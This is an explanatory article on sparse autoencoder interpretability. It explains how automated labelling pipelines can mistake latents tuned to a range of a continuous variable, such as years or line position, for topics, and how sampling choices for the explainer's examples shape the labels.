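# Automated labels that mistake positions on a continuous scale for topics or eras

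## Latents, tuning curves and automated labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units called latents. Each latent is inactive on most text. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have a second language model write a short label based on them.

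Automated labeling can go wrong when a latent responds to a range of a continuous scale. For example, a latent might be active on years around 1943, responding strongly to 1942 and 1944, about half as strongly to 1950, and not at all to 1960. Much of what people write about 1943 concerns the war, so the passages that activate the latent most strongly are mostly about the war. The second model reads them and labels the latent "World War II", even though it tracks a position on a timeline rather than a subject. Such labels are easy to find. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, labels one in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI language model) "references to specific years, particularly during World War II". The output words this latent promotes most are 1942, 1943 and 1944, but these come from its output weights and don't show how it responds to a passage about 1950.

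### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers at every layer, the activation vector. The individual entries are hard to read, because most of them rise and fall with several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the vector with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are on at once. It does so in two steps:

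a = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d a + b_d

Here x is the activation vector and a is the sparse code, a list with one number for each latent. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the latent's activation on that token. Each latent also has a fixed direction, a column of W_d. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x.

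Training minimises a loss made up of the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on activity in the code (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*). The penalty keeps most latents at zero. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), typically under 1% of latents are active for any one input.

Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept and that its activation measures how strongly the concept is present. Kim and colleagues describe one latent that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Presence or absence describes mathematics or a typo reasonably well, but it describes a year poorly because a year has a value. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy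 and Whiteley (2025) isolated the year-related part of GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a single winding curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Such a curve is a feature manifold, which is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations that represents the values of a continuous variable in a model.

In the encoder formula, the weighted sum is largest where the curve extends farthest in the direction of the latent's encoder weights. It decreases on either side and can become negative farther away, where ReLU sets the activation to zero. The latent is therefore active on only one stretch of the curve. If the curve is a perfect circle, the weighted sum is a cosine plus a constant, and the activation is a cosine with its lower part cut off. Several latents can together cover the curve, each active on a different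 region, which is called tiling.

### Tuning curves and coarse coding

Neuroscientists have long worked with units that respond this way. Their standard description of a sensory neuron is its tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line or the direction of the wind. A latent's tuning curve plots its mean activation against a variable such as the year or the temperature. A latent is bump-tuned if that curve peaks at one value and falls off on both sides.

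Researchers have long named units after the peaks of their tuning curves. They typically label orientation columns in the visual cortex, for example, by the angle that evokes the most activity. Butts and Goldman describe a long-running disagreement about whether this is sensible. A bell-shaped tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a small change in the stimulus barely alters the response there, while the same change on the flanks alters it much more. They calculated which stimuli a neuron with such a curve encodes best. With little noise, these were 37 degrees from the peak, close to the steepest part of the curve, but with four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak.

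A peak label is therefore reasonable for judging whether a stimulus is anywhere near the peak value, but much less useful for finer distinctions. The strongest examples of a bump-tuned latent all come from the flat top of its tuning curve, where activations are nearly equal. An automated explainer that reads only those examples has little evidence that the activation depends on the year at all.

The brain can make a precise estimate from broadly tuned neurons by combining the responses of many. Butts and Goldman give the example of the cricket, which has four wind-sensitive neurons with broad tuning curves that peak 90 degrees apart. An intermediate firing rate in one neuron fits two wind directions, one on each side of its peak, and the neighbouring neurons' firing rates distinguish between them.

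This arrangement is called coarse coding. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) proposes it as an alternative to dedicating one unit to each value the system must tell apart. Each unit covers a large zone, the zones overlap, and the system reads the value from the whole set of active units. Each unit is less precise, but "the combination of active units is far more specific".

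Their argument for efficiency doesn't apply to years, which have only one dimension. With n units that are simply on or off, zones of radius r and a variable with k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1). Doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 32 in six dimensions but has no effect in one. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* also states that coarse coding does not help in one dimension, so this saving can't be the reason why a latent would respond to a broad range of years. The code can still be read in the same way, because latents have graded activations and the relative strengths of two neighbours can pick out a value between their peaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten latents with overlapping tuning curves for the number of characters in a line of text, and compares them to place cells,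 the neurons that track an animal's location.

Labelling a single latent is awkward because the group as a whole represents the variable, and each latent covers only part of it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, warn that someone who inspects one latent alone may find no meaning in it or, worse, a spurious one.

### From examples to a label

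A researcher who already suspected that a latent tracked the year could plot its tuning curve to check. But there are too many latents and plausible variables to check every combination by hand. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the usual number of latents at between 100,000 and 10 million per model. In early 2026, Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million latents from ten models in Google's Gemma 3 family, including latents from transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. Studies that rely on manual inspection tend to cover about a hundred latents.

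*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for the automated pipeline, which has three steps. First, the researchers run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. Next, they show some of the active passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes the label. Finally, they give the label and a mixture of passages to another language model, the scorer, which predicts where the latent is active. The better its predictions match the recorded activations, the higher the label's score. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer has to predict and which passages it sees. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the labels costs $200 per million latents.

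Labels tend to be short noun phrases. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) illustrate the method with "references to the 1980s", the kind of label that a bump-tuned latent peaking near 1984 would attract. McCann examined 722 latents labelled by human experts and found that the labels averaged just under three words, which McCann considers typical of automated labels too. Three words are enough for "World War II", but a phrase that gives a variable, a peak and a rate of fading needs about ten.

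Brevity is only a convention, however, and explainers sometimes break it. Neuronpedia's automated label for another GPT-2 small latent mentions early to mid-20th century years, then adds "approximately 1900-1950" in brackets. This gives a range but no peak.

### An invented latent for 1943

With real latents it is hard to prove that a label is wrong, because, as Kim and colleagues stress, there is no ground truth to check it against. An invented latent avoids the problem, since its behaviour is known exactly. The one defined here does not come from any model. Its activation on a passage that mentions the year y is

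a(y) = exp(−(y − 1943)² / 72), set to zero wherever this falls below 0.1.

This is a bell curve centred on 1943 with a standard deviation of 6 years (72 is twice the square of 6). The activation is 1.00 at 1943, 0.80 at 1939, 0.51 at 1950 and 0.25 at 1953. The cut-off at 0.1 makes the latent active only for the years 1931 to 1955. Its activation is zero on any passage that mentions no year, whatever the passage is about.

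A single clean bump is the simplest case in which the labelling error can arise, but real year latents are messier. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for years in several sparse autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the autoencoders had latents that follow the last digit of the year, and so become active again every ten years, as well as latents that carry information about the decade.

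The invented latent is ambiguous on its own, which coarse coding resolves by combining latents. An activation of 0.51 could mean either 1936 or 1950, because both are seven years from the peak. A second latent with the same shape but a peak at 1955 would have an activation of 0.71 for 1950 and zero for 1936, so the two activations together would distinguish the two years.

The 1943 latent could be labelled in two ways. A topic label names a discrete subject, event or era, in this case "World War II". A position label names the variable, where the response peaks and how fast it fades, in this case "years near 1943, fading to nothing by about 1930 and 1956".

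The latent is active in 25 years, and only seven of them, 1939 to 1945, are war years. If every year came up equally often in text, those seven would account for about 45% of the latent's total activation. An explainer could still easily produce the topic label, because the only years with an activation above 0.9 are the war years 1941 to 1945.

The latent's true activation is 0.51 on a 1950 farm report that lists wheat yields and milk prices and doesn't mention the war. A scorer that relies on the topic label should predict no activation for this report. A scorer with the position label should predict moderate activation, since 1950 is well inside the range but some way from the peak.

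The predictions reverse for an account of a battle that describes tanks, a river crossing and a German retreat but never gives a year. A scorer using the topic label expects strong activity, while a scorer using the position label has no reason to expect any, and the true activation is zero.

This second case is simpler than it would be in a real model. A language model may well infer 1944 from the word "Normandy", and a latent that tracked the inferred year would then be active on a battle account with no date. The invented latent responds only to a year stated in the passage, so the two labels lead to opposite predictions here. They lead to the same prediction for a dispatch from the front dated 1943, so no number of such dispatches could show which label is right.

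## How many latents share one continuous variable

The invented latent is a realistic example only if trained autoencoders give separate latents to separate stretches of a timeline. The number of latents determines how long each stretch is. With peaks 12 years apart, like the 1943 and 1955 latents above, eight or nine latents would cover the twentieth century. The labelling error arises when each latent covers more than one year but not the whole century, since a single latent for "any year" would need no position label, and a hundred latents with one year each could be named after their years.

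### Calendar latents in GPT-2

A 2024 study of calendar words in GPT-2 compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest had one weekday latent, which was strongly active on all seven days. The largest had ten, of which three responded to every day and seven responded to one day each. Months split in much the same way. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace one broad latent in a smaller one.

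Calendar years split less cleanly into separate latents. Only the largest autoencoders had more than a few latents for single years between 1950 and 2020. Most year latents were active on a range of years, or on a pattern such as the start and end of each decade. The single-year latents were mainly for recent years, and latents for earlier years covered wider ranges, probably because GPT-2's training text mentions recent years more often.

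The weekday counts need some caution because the seven single-day latents may have wider tuning curves than their description suggests. To find these latents, the researchers took the 20 samples that activated each latent most and checked that the most active word in every sample was the same day. A latent that peaked on Tuesday and was half as active on Monday and Wednesday would also pass this check.

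### Why a sparsity penalty favours local latents

A larger autoencoder can lower its loss by splitting a variable among more latents, even when the model represents that variable as one smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues showed this with points on a circle of radius 1. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of all activations. Four latents, with directions right, up, left and down, are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. The loss still fell slightly as they moved to 8 latents and then to 24, and it levelled off only after dozens. With more latents, each one was active on a shorter arc.

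The saving comes from the penalty. Suppose the latents' directions are evenly spaced and have length 1. A point exactly along one direction needs a single latent with an activation of 1. A point between two directions needs both latents, and their activations add up to more than 1 because each latent contributes a sideways part that the other has to cancel. With four latents, the worst-placed points are 45 degrees from the two nearest directions and need an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total.

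For n latents (four or more), the average total over the whole circle is (n/π)·tan(π/n), if the autoencoder reconstructs every point exactly and as cheaply as possible:

| Latents | Share of the circle on which each is active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | one half | 1.27 |
| 8 | one quarter | 1.05 |
| 24 | one twelfth | 1.006 |

The total can never fall below 1, so the first few added latents reduce it most. These figures are ideal, because a ReLU encoder can produce the code with the lowest total exactly with four latents but only roughly with more. That code has a sharp corner at each latent's peak, where a ReLU latent's response is rounded.

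Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes the argument for data in general, not only for a circle. If a data point activates two latents, a third latent that points straight at it could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, splitting can therefore continue until every ray of data (the points that lie in the same direction from the autoencoder's constant offset) has its own latent. It can stop sooner, once the error on every data point is no larger than the weight of the penalty.

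Theoretical neuroscience has a similar result for a different objective, which amounts to soft clustering. According to *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), the best representation of a circle under that objective consists of overlapping local receptive fields. With infinitely many units, each field has the same cut-off cosine shape as a ReLU latent's response on a circle.

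Dorrell also derives a condition that explains why the weekday latent splits. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. A "Tuesday" latent would break this rule if there were also an "any weekday" latent, but seven latents for separate days would not. The three all-day latents in the largest GPT-2 autoencoder look like exceptions, but they would satisfy the condition if each were inactive on some mentions of every day. This seems the more likely explanation, since Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations.

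### Could one curve absorb most of the latents?

An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so each extra latent on a common curve is one fewer for something rarer. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as an allocation problem. Feature i occurs in a fraction p_i of the data and receives n_i latents, which leaves a loss of L_i(n_i) whenever it occurs. Training then amounts to choosing the n_i that minimise

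Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N,

where N is the total number of latents. If a feature is simply present or absent, its first latent removes all the loss that can be removed and a second adds nothing. An autoencoder for such features would learn the N most common ones. A curve is different because its loss can keep falling a little with every latent.

Suppose that this loss falls as n^(−β) and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to N, its number of latents. If β is smaller, latents accumulate on the common curves, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell slowly, and every other feature was either present or absent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million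 features.

Nobody knows α and β for real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They guessed from the scaling laws of language models that α is between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call these guesses highly speculative. With those values, latents would accumulate on a single variable, and one as common as the year could have thousands of them.

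On the circle, every point is the same distance from the centre, but real activations also vary in how strongly a feature is present, which moves points towards or away from the centre. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, and the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a ring in a plane. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant that sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance the more realistic case and this result probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

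Dorrell's theory does not predict this. A thick ring has the same rays as a thin circle, so an ideal dictionary would still tile it. But the theory leaves out the encoder, which probably prevents this tiling. A ReLU latent is active on a narrow arc only if its encoder adds a negative constant, so that the weighted sum must exceed a threshold. Suppose a latent is active within 45 degrees of its peak for points at distance 1 from the center. At distance 2 the weighted sum doubles, and the latent is active out to 69 degrees. At distance 0.5 it is never active. The arc stays the same at every distance only if the threshold is zero, and then it covers half the circle. Four such latents reconstruct every point in the ring, which fits the plateau.

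If this explanation is right, a TopK autoencoder could in principle tile a thick ring. It keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Doubling an input's distance from the centre doubles all the weighted sums but doesn't change their ranking, as long as the encoder adds no constants. The experiments on rings covered only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for very fine tiling in autoencoders for real models. Neighbouring latents on a finely tiled curve should have directions with a cosine similarity close to 1. In Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In the autoencoder the researchers inspected, the neighbour was always a dead latent, which had not activated in more than 250 million tokens.

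This is decent evidence against thousands of latents on one simple curve, but it can't rule out fewer latents spaced further apart. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.966, just below that cut-off. With eight latents the similarity is 0.71, which would not stand out.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case of tiling in a large model involves position in a line of text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts the line breaks must track how many characters have passed since the last one. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones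 at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Then they averaged each latent's activation at every character count.

The researchers used these averages to find the ten character-count latents mentioned earlier, all with smooth tuning curves. They had noticed two of the ten early on, one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at 45 to 65. The curves widen as the count grows, so latents for late positions in a line are less precise than latents for early ones, as in biological number perception. About two of the ten are active for most character counts.

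The activations lie along a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them for each of the 150 possible counts and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variance between the averages. A reconstruction from only the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Replacing the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, so Haiku uses the curve that the ten latents approximate.

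The tuning curves show that only about two of the ten latents are active at any count, and which two changes along the line. If the latents came in opposite pairs, one for each of the six dimensions, about half of them would be active. The arrangement is therefore different from opposite pairs, even though ten latents in six dimensions is close to the two per dimension at which the thick-ring autoencoders levelled off. One reason may be that the points on this curve have similar lengths, according to Gurnee and colleagues, which makes the curve more like the thin circle than the thick ring.

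Dictionaries of different sizes contained character-count latents with very similar ranges, so the extra latents in the larger ones did not divide the line more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors the pattern. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't keep adding latents to this curve. It is weaker evidence about years, which have no such natural starting point in text.

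Some splitting did occur along a second variable. Three latents were active between about 20 and 45 characters. One responded in lines of any width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. A label that gave only a variable, a peak and a rate of fading would be the same for all three.

The researchers at first had dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text. They couldn't tell how the latents differed by reading the passages that activated them, and the differences became clear only when they measured the latents on the synthetic text. An automated explainer usually gets passages like the ones they first read.

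### Years, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

The character count is one variable in one model, and people rarely write about it. Bhalla and colleagues examined more familiar variables in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder, most with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents: a standard type with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, and two variants of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. To get activations for a known value, they put the value into a short fixed sentence. They used 199 sentences for the year data, each giving only a date, along with 420 combinations of a time and a weekday, 150 temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit, and about 900 colours written as the hexadecimal codes that web pages use.

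The days formed a circle, the temperatures a line, the years a helix and the colours a curved surface. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations along these shapes and watched the model's output. On the temperature line, the probabilities of descriptions such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. Fixed sentences are also useful for studying labels, because a sentence that contains only a date has no tanks or treaties in it. A latent active on that sentence must be responding to the year or to something the model infers from the year.

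Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape.

In *compact capture*, a small, fixed group of latents is active for every value of the variable, and the value is encoded only in their relative strengths. The group has no more latents than the space containing the shape has dimensions, so a circle takes two. The thick-ring autoencoders came close, but used twice as many latents because activations can't be negative.

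In *shattering*, each stretch of the curve has its own latent, and when one is active the others are mostly inactive. The number of latents then depends on the curve's length.

In *dilution*, several latents cover each stretch of the curve, and the active group changes gradually along it. Many of the latents are partly redundant, and the latents often outnumber the dimensions by about ten to one.

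A bump-tuned latent can occur under shattering or dilution. Under compact capture, there may be no latent that stands for 1943 in particular.

A test on artificial data suggests that the outcome depends partly on how many latents the autoencoder can activate at once. Bhalla and colleagues built each data point by adding up four shapes from a stock of 48, which included circles, spheres and helices. They then trained TopK autoencoders with limits ranging from 3 to 25 active latents per point. Compact capture worked best when the limit was near four. Below that, unrelated shapes shared latents, and well above it, the result shifted toward dilution.

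The Llama autoencoders were in the diluted regime too. For each variable, the researchers added latents one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions before it levelled off. On this evidence, if a real latent peaks near 1943, other latents are probably active on many of the same years, with somewhat different curves.

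Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the ten latents most relevant to years in each autoencoder, and the curves were smooth, local and overlapping. The helix may explain why some of these latents follow the last digit of the year and others the decade. If the helix makes one full turn every ten years, a latent whose encoder weights point outwards from the axis will be active once per turn, while one whose weights point along the axis will respond to slow movement through the century. The GPT-2 latents for the start and end of decades, found two years earlier, are consistent with this explanation.

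A single bump is therefore only one of the shapes that year latents take, and a correct label has to fit the shape. For a latent that is active on 1933, 1943 and 1953, "years ending in 3" would be right, while "World War II" and "years near 1943" would both be wrong. For a latent that is active throughout the 1940s and inactive for other years, "the 1940s" is a correct label, even though it names an era.

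The weekday latents came closer to clean tiling. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle of days, coloured each point by its most active latent, and found that each day had its own region. The TopK autoencoders divided the regions by angle, as one would expect if the ranking of the latents ignores distance from the centre, and the L1 autoencoders divided them with straight lines. This kind of map shows only the strongest latent at each point, so it can't show whether the Tuesday latent is also weakly active on Wednesday. The colour latents were less tidy, and many responded to a mixture of hues.

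Autoencoders also differ in how they divide a variable into latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents' directions agreed only weakly across autoencoders, but that activations along a single variable, such as the year, agreed strongly. Different autoencoders seem to preserve the same timeline but divide it at different points. A second autoencoder for the same layer might have latents that peak at 1938 and 1949 but none that peaks at 1943. It could represent 1943 just as accurately by combining those two, but an explainer that labelled its latents one at a time would have different ranges of years to name.

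## Which examples the explainer sees

The explainer has no access to a tuning curve, so any mention of years or wars in its label must come from the few dozen short passages it reads or from its general knowledge. For a bump-tuned latent, the usual ways of choosing and trimming those passages tend to hide the continuous variable and emphasize the topic.

### From a corpus to a prompt

Paulo and colleagues fed their 10 million tokens of web text to the model in 256-token passages. A pipeline that uses top-activating examples ranks such passages by the highest activation in each. It crops a window around the active tokens, marks those tokens with delimiters such as double angle brackets, and pastes the excerpts into a prompt.

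In Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Its instructions were to describe what the examples had in common and to keep the answer short. A list after each excerpt gave the marked tokens and the strength of each activation as a small whole number. In one worked example from the prompt, the words "over", "the" and "moon" have strengths of 5, 6 and 9.

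### What ranking does to a bump

Suppose a pipeline keeps only the passages whose activation is above a fraction t of the latent's peak. For a bell curve with centre c and standard deviation s, it keeps a passage that names the year y if

exp(−(y − c)² / 2s²) > t.

Taking logarithms gives (y − c)² < 2s² ln(1/t), so every year that survives lies within

s·√(2 ln(1/t))

of the centre. The invented latent has its centre at 1943 and an s of 6 years, which gives the following selections:

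| Threshold t | Greatest distance from 1943, in years | Years kept | War years among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1941 to 1945 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 1939 to 1947 | 7 of 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 1936 to 1950 | 7 of 15 |
| 0.1 (the latent's own cut-off) | 12.9 | 1931 to 1955 | 7 of 25 |

The distance is proportional to s, so the explainer sees more years for a broader latent but the same share of the latent's range. At t = 0.9, that share is about a fifth.

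Pipelines usually fix the number of examples rather than the activation threshold. Suppose the invented latent is active on 200 passages in the corpus, spread evenly over its 25 years. Each year then has eight passages, and the top 40 are those that name 1941 to 1945. This latent activates fairly rarely by the standards of Paulo and colleagues' data, where about 30% of the latents in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. A bigger corpus makes the selection narrower. If the latent had 1,000 active passages, 40 of them would name 1943, and those would fill the whole prompt.

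Drawing at random from a longer list of top examples helps only if the list extends beyond the extreme end of the scale. *FADE* (2025) draws from the top 1,000 passages to avoid outliers, but those are still only the top 0.001% of the dataset.

Real latents are noisier than the invented one because their activation also depends on the other words in the passage. Passages from neighbouring years therefore mix into the top of the ranking. This may not help the explainer much, because passages with words that raise the activation rank higher. The curve is so flat at the top that 1941 and 1943 differ by only about 5%. If war vocabulary raised the latent's activation by that much, a war passage from 1941 would tie with a farming passage from 1943.

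### What the corpus adds

The top examples also share whatever subject usually accompanies those years in the corpus. If 80% of the passages naming a year from 1941 to 1945 concern the war, about eight of the ten top examples should mention it, and the chance that at least six do is 97%. These numbers depend only on the corpus and on which years the ranking selects, so they would be the same even if the latent had no connection with war.

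Showing more of the top examples doesn't change the proportion. Out of 40, about 32 should concern the war. The other eight could be very informative to a careful explainer, because each names a year from the same short period without mentioning any fighting. But an explainer that looks for the most common theme will treat them as exceptions.

Researchers first described this problem in ordinary neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early Google language model and collected, from each of several corpora, the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Across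 four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions in the model's activation space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions), and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and 80% is too large to be due to chance. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a coherent theme among a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

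The problem is probably less severe for sparse autoencoders, whose latents behave differently from random ones. When Paulo and colleagues labelled a randomly initialised autoencoder, the labels predicted activity little better than chance, while labels for trained latents did much better. A year latent is still a hard case, because 1943 really is associated with the war, and that association appears in almost any general corpus.

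Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on more than one corpus. In a corpus of agricultural reports, the top examples for the invented latent would be about wartime harvests and milk prices, and the explainer might well produce a label about farming. The conflict between that label and "World War II" would show that both labels are wrong. Swapping one general web corpus for another is unlikely to reveal the mistake, since both would associate 1943 with the war.

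Stable wording doesn't show that a label is correct. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples and the explainer, and found that the labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot. Kim and colleagues use agreement among three explainers as a sign of reliability, but warn that the explainers may share biases. Shared examples can also produce agreement, since three explainers that read the same ten war dispatches will probably give similar labels.

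A pipeline can also choose varied examples from a single corpus. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compares top-activating examples with sets chosen so that the texts share as few content words as possible. For the invented latent, this rule would favour the minority of passages without war vocabulary. The paper also takes its main set of top examples from separate documents, which at least prevents one long history of the war from supplying all of them.

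### What a short excerpt leaves out

If a latent is active on the year itself, the cropped excerpt will include the year. But a language model can keep track of a date after it appears, and a real latent might stay active for several paragraphs after "In the spring of 1943". An excerpt from the third paragraph could then mention a river crossing and a retreat but no date, which would leave the explainer with only a topic to name.

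Position in a line of text is harder to work out from an excerpt. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the 32-token excerpts cover about 130 characters. The active token can fall anywhere in the excerpt, so sometimes almost nothing precedes it. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a shorter window of 21 tokens, with ten on each side of the centre, which gives about 40 characters of preceding text. If a character-count latent peaks 45 characters after a line break, the break would usually fall just outside that window. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses sequences of only 16 tokens.

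In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show the explainer up to 32 tokens before the active one, which would include the line break for most of the character-count latents. The explainer would still have to count the characters in each excerpt and notice that the counts were similar.

Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on latents that depend on long contexts, and left those latents for later work. Longer excerpts would have meant fewer examples or a more expensive explainer. They tried several excerpt lengths, and the typical score barely changed. This is weak evidence about latents that track a position, because they are rare and their scores would barely affect an average over hundreds of latents.

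Researchers can avoid this problem by finding such latents without reading any text. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the same labelling tool, looked for latents in GPT-2 autoencoders that respond to a token's position in the whole context. It measured how much information each latent's activity carried about position, and found that fewer than 0.1% of the latents in any layer were positional. No excerpt could have revealed this variable, because cropping removes the token's position in the whole context.

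### Sampling beyond the top

An obvious remedy for narrow selection is to include weaker activations. In work first released in 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared three sources of examples for more than 500 latents: the passages with the strongest activations, a random sample of all active passages, and a sample with equal numbers from each quantile of activation strength. They tested the resulting labels on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the distribution, and 100 inactive ones.

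Labels from top examples were narrower. They excluded inactive passages better but missed more of the active ones, and their accuracy dropped faster as activations weakened. The label "World War II" would miss the invented latent's weaker activations in the same way.

The overall differences were small compared with the variation from one latent to the next. When the scorer had to pick out active passages, its median accuracy was 72% with labels from top examples and 74% with labels from random or quantile examples. When it had to judge whether the right tokens were marked, its accuracy was 73% for top examples, 76% for random ones and 77% for quantiles. Top examples scored slightly higher on a third measure, based on the similarity between text embeddings.

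EleutherAI had reported the same pattern for GPT-2 slightly earlier and noted that scores should rise when the examples used to write a label resemble those used to test it. Some of the advantage of broad sampling therefore comes from this resemblance. This is not a problem for a bump-tuned latent, because a correct label has to cover the sides of the curve as well as the peak.

Broad sampling can also make a label worse. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each outcome:

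- For one latent, the top examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole distribution added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and accuracy at picking out active passages rose from 74% to 93%.
- For another, the top examples produced a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 89%. The broader sample led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, and accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

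The best argument for showing the explainer only examples near the top of the activation range is that weak activations are often noise, as they are for the food latent. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) warns that extreme examples may be untypical, but uses the top ten partly because of this noise. For a bump-tuned latent, however, an activation of 0.25 on 1953 is a point on the tuning curve and as informative as the peak. We can't know in advance which kind of latent a pipeline is labeling.

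Later papers differ in which examples they show the explainer. *SAEBench* combines the top examples with others drawn with probability proportional to their activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the numbers as ten top examples and five drawn this way, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still uses them. Zhang and Wang show the explainer only the top 20 sequences. Delisle and Tan use up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the active passages.

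If every year came up equally often, with at least ten passages each, Zhang and Wang's rule would select no passages from outside the war years for the invented latent. The *SAEBench* rule would select about three out of 15, and Delisle and Tan's about 14 out of 30.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) goes further and samples from the entire distribution, then groups the examples by the internal circuits that activated the latent. This helps when a latent has several unrelated triggers, because the label would otherwise depend on which trigger dominates the top examples. It could make the label for a bump worse if the groups split one continuous range into the Depression, the war and the 1950s.

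### What quantiles show, and what they hide

Quantile sampling helps with a bump because it forces the selection down both sides of the curve. If every year is equally common, the invented latent's active passages divide roughly like this:

| Quarter of the active passages | Distance from 1943 | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | up to 3 years | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Second | 3 to 6 years | 0.61 to 0.88 |
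| Third | 6 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Weakest | 9 to 12 years | 0.14 to 0.32 |

With five examples from each quarter, only five or six of the 20 should come from the war years. The rest would include passages from the early 1930s and the 1950s, which the label "World War II" doesn't fit.

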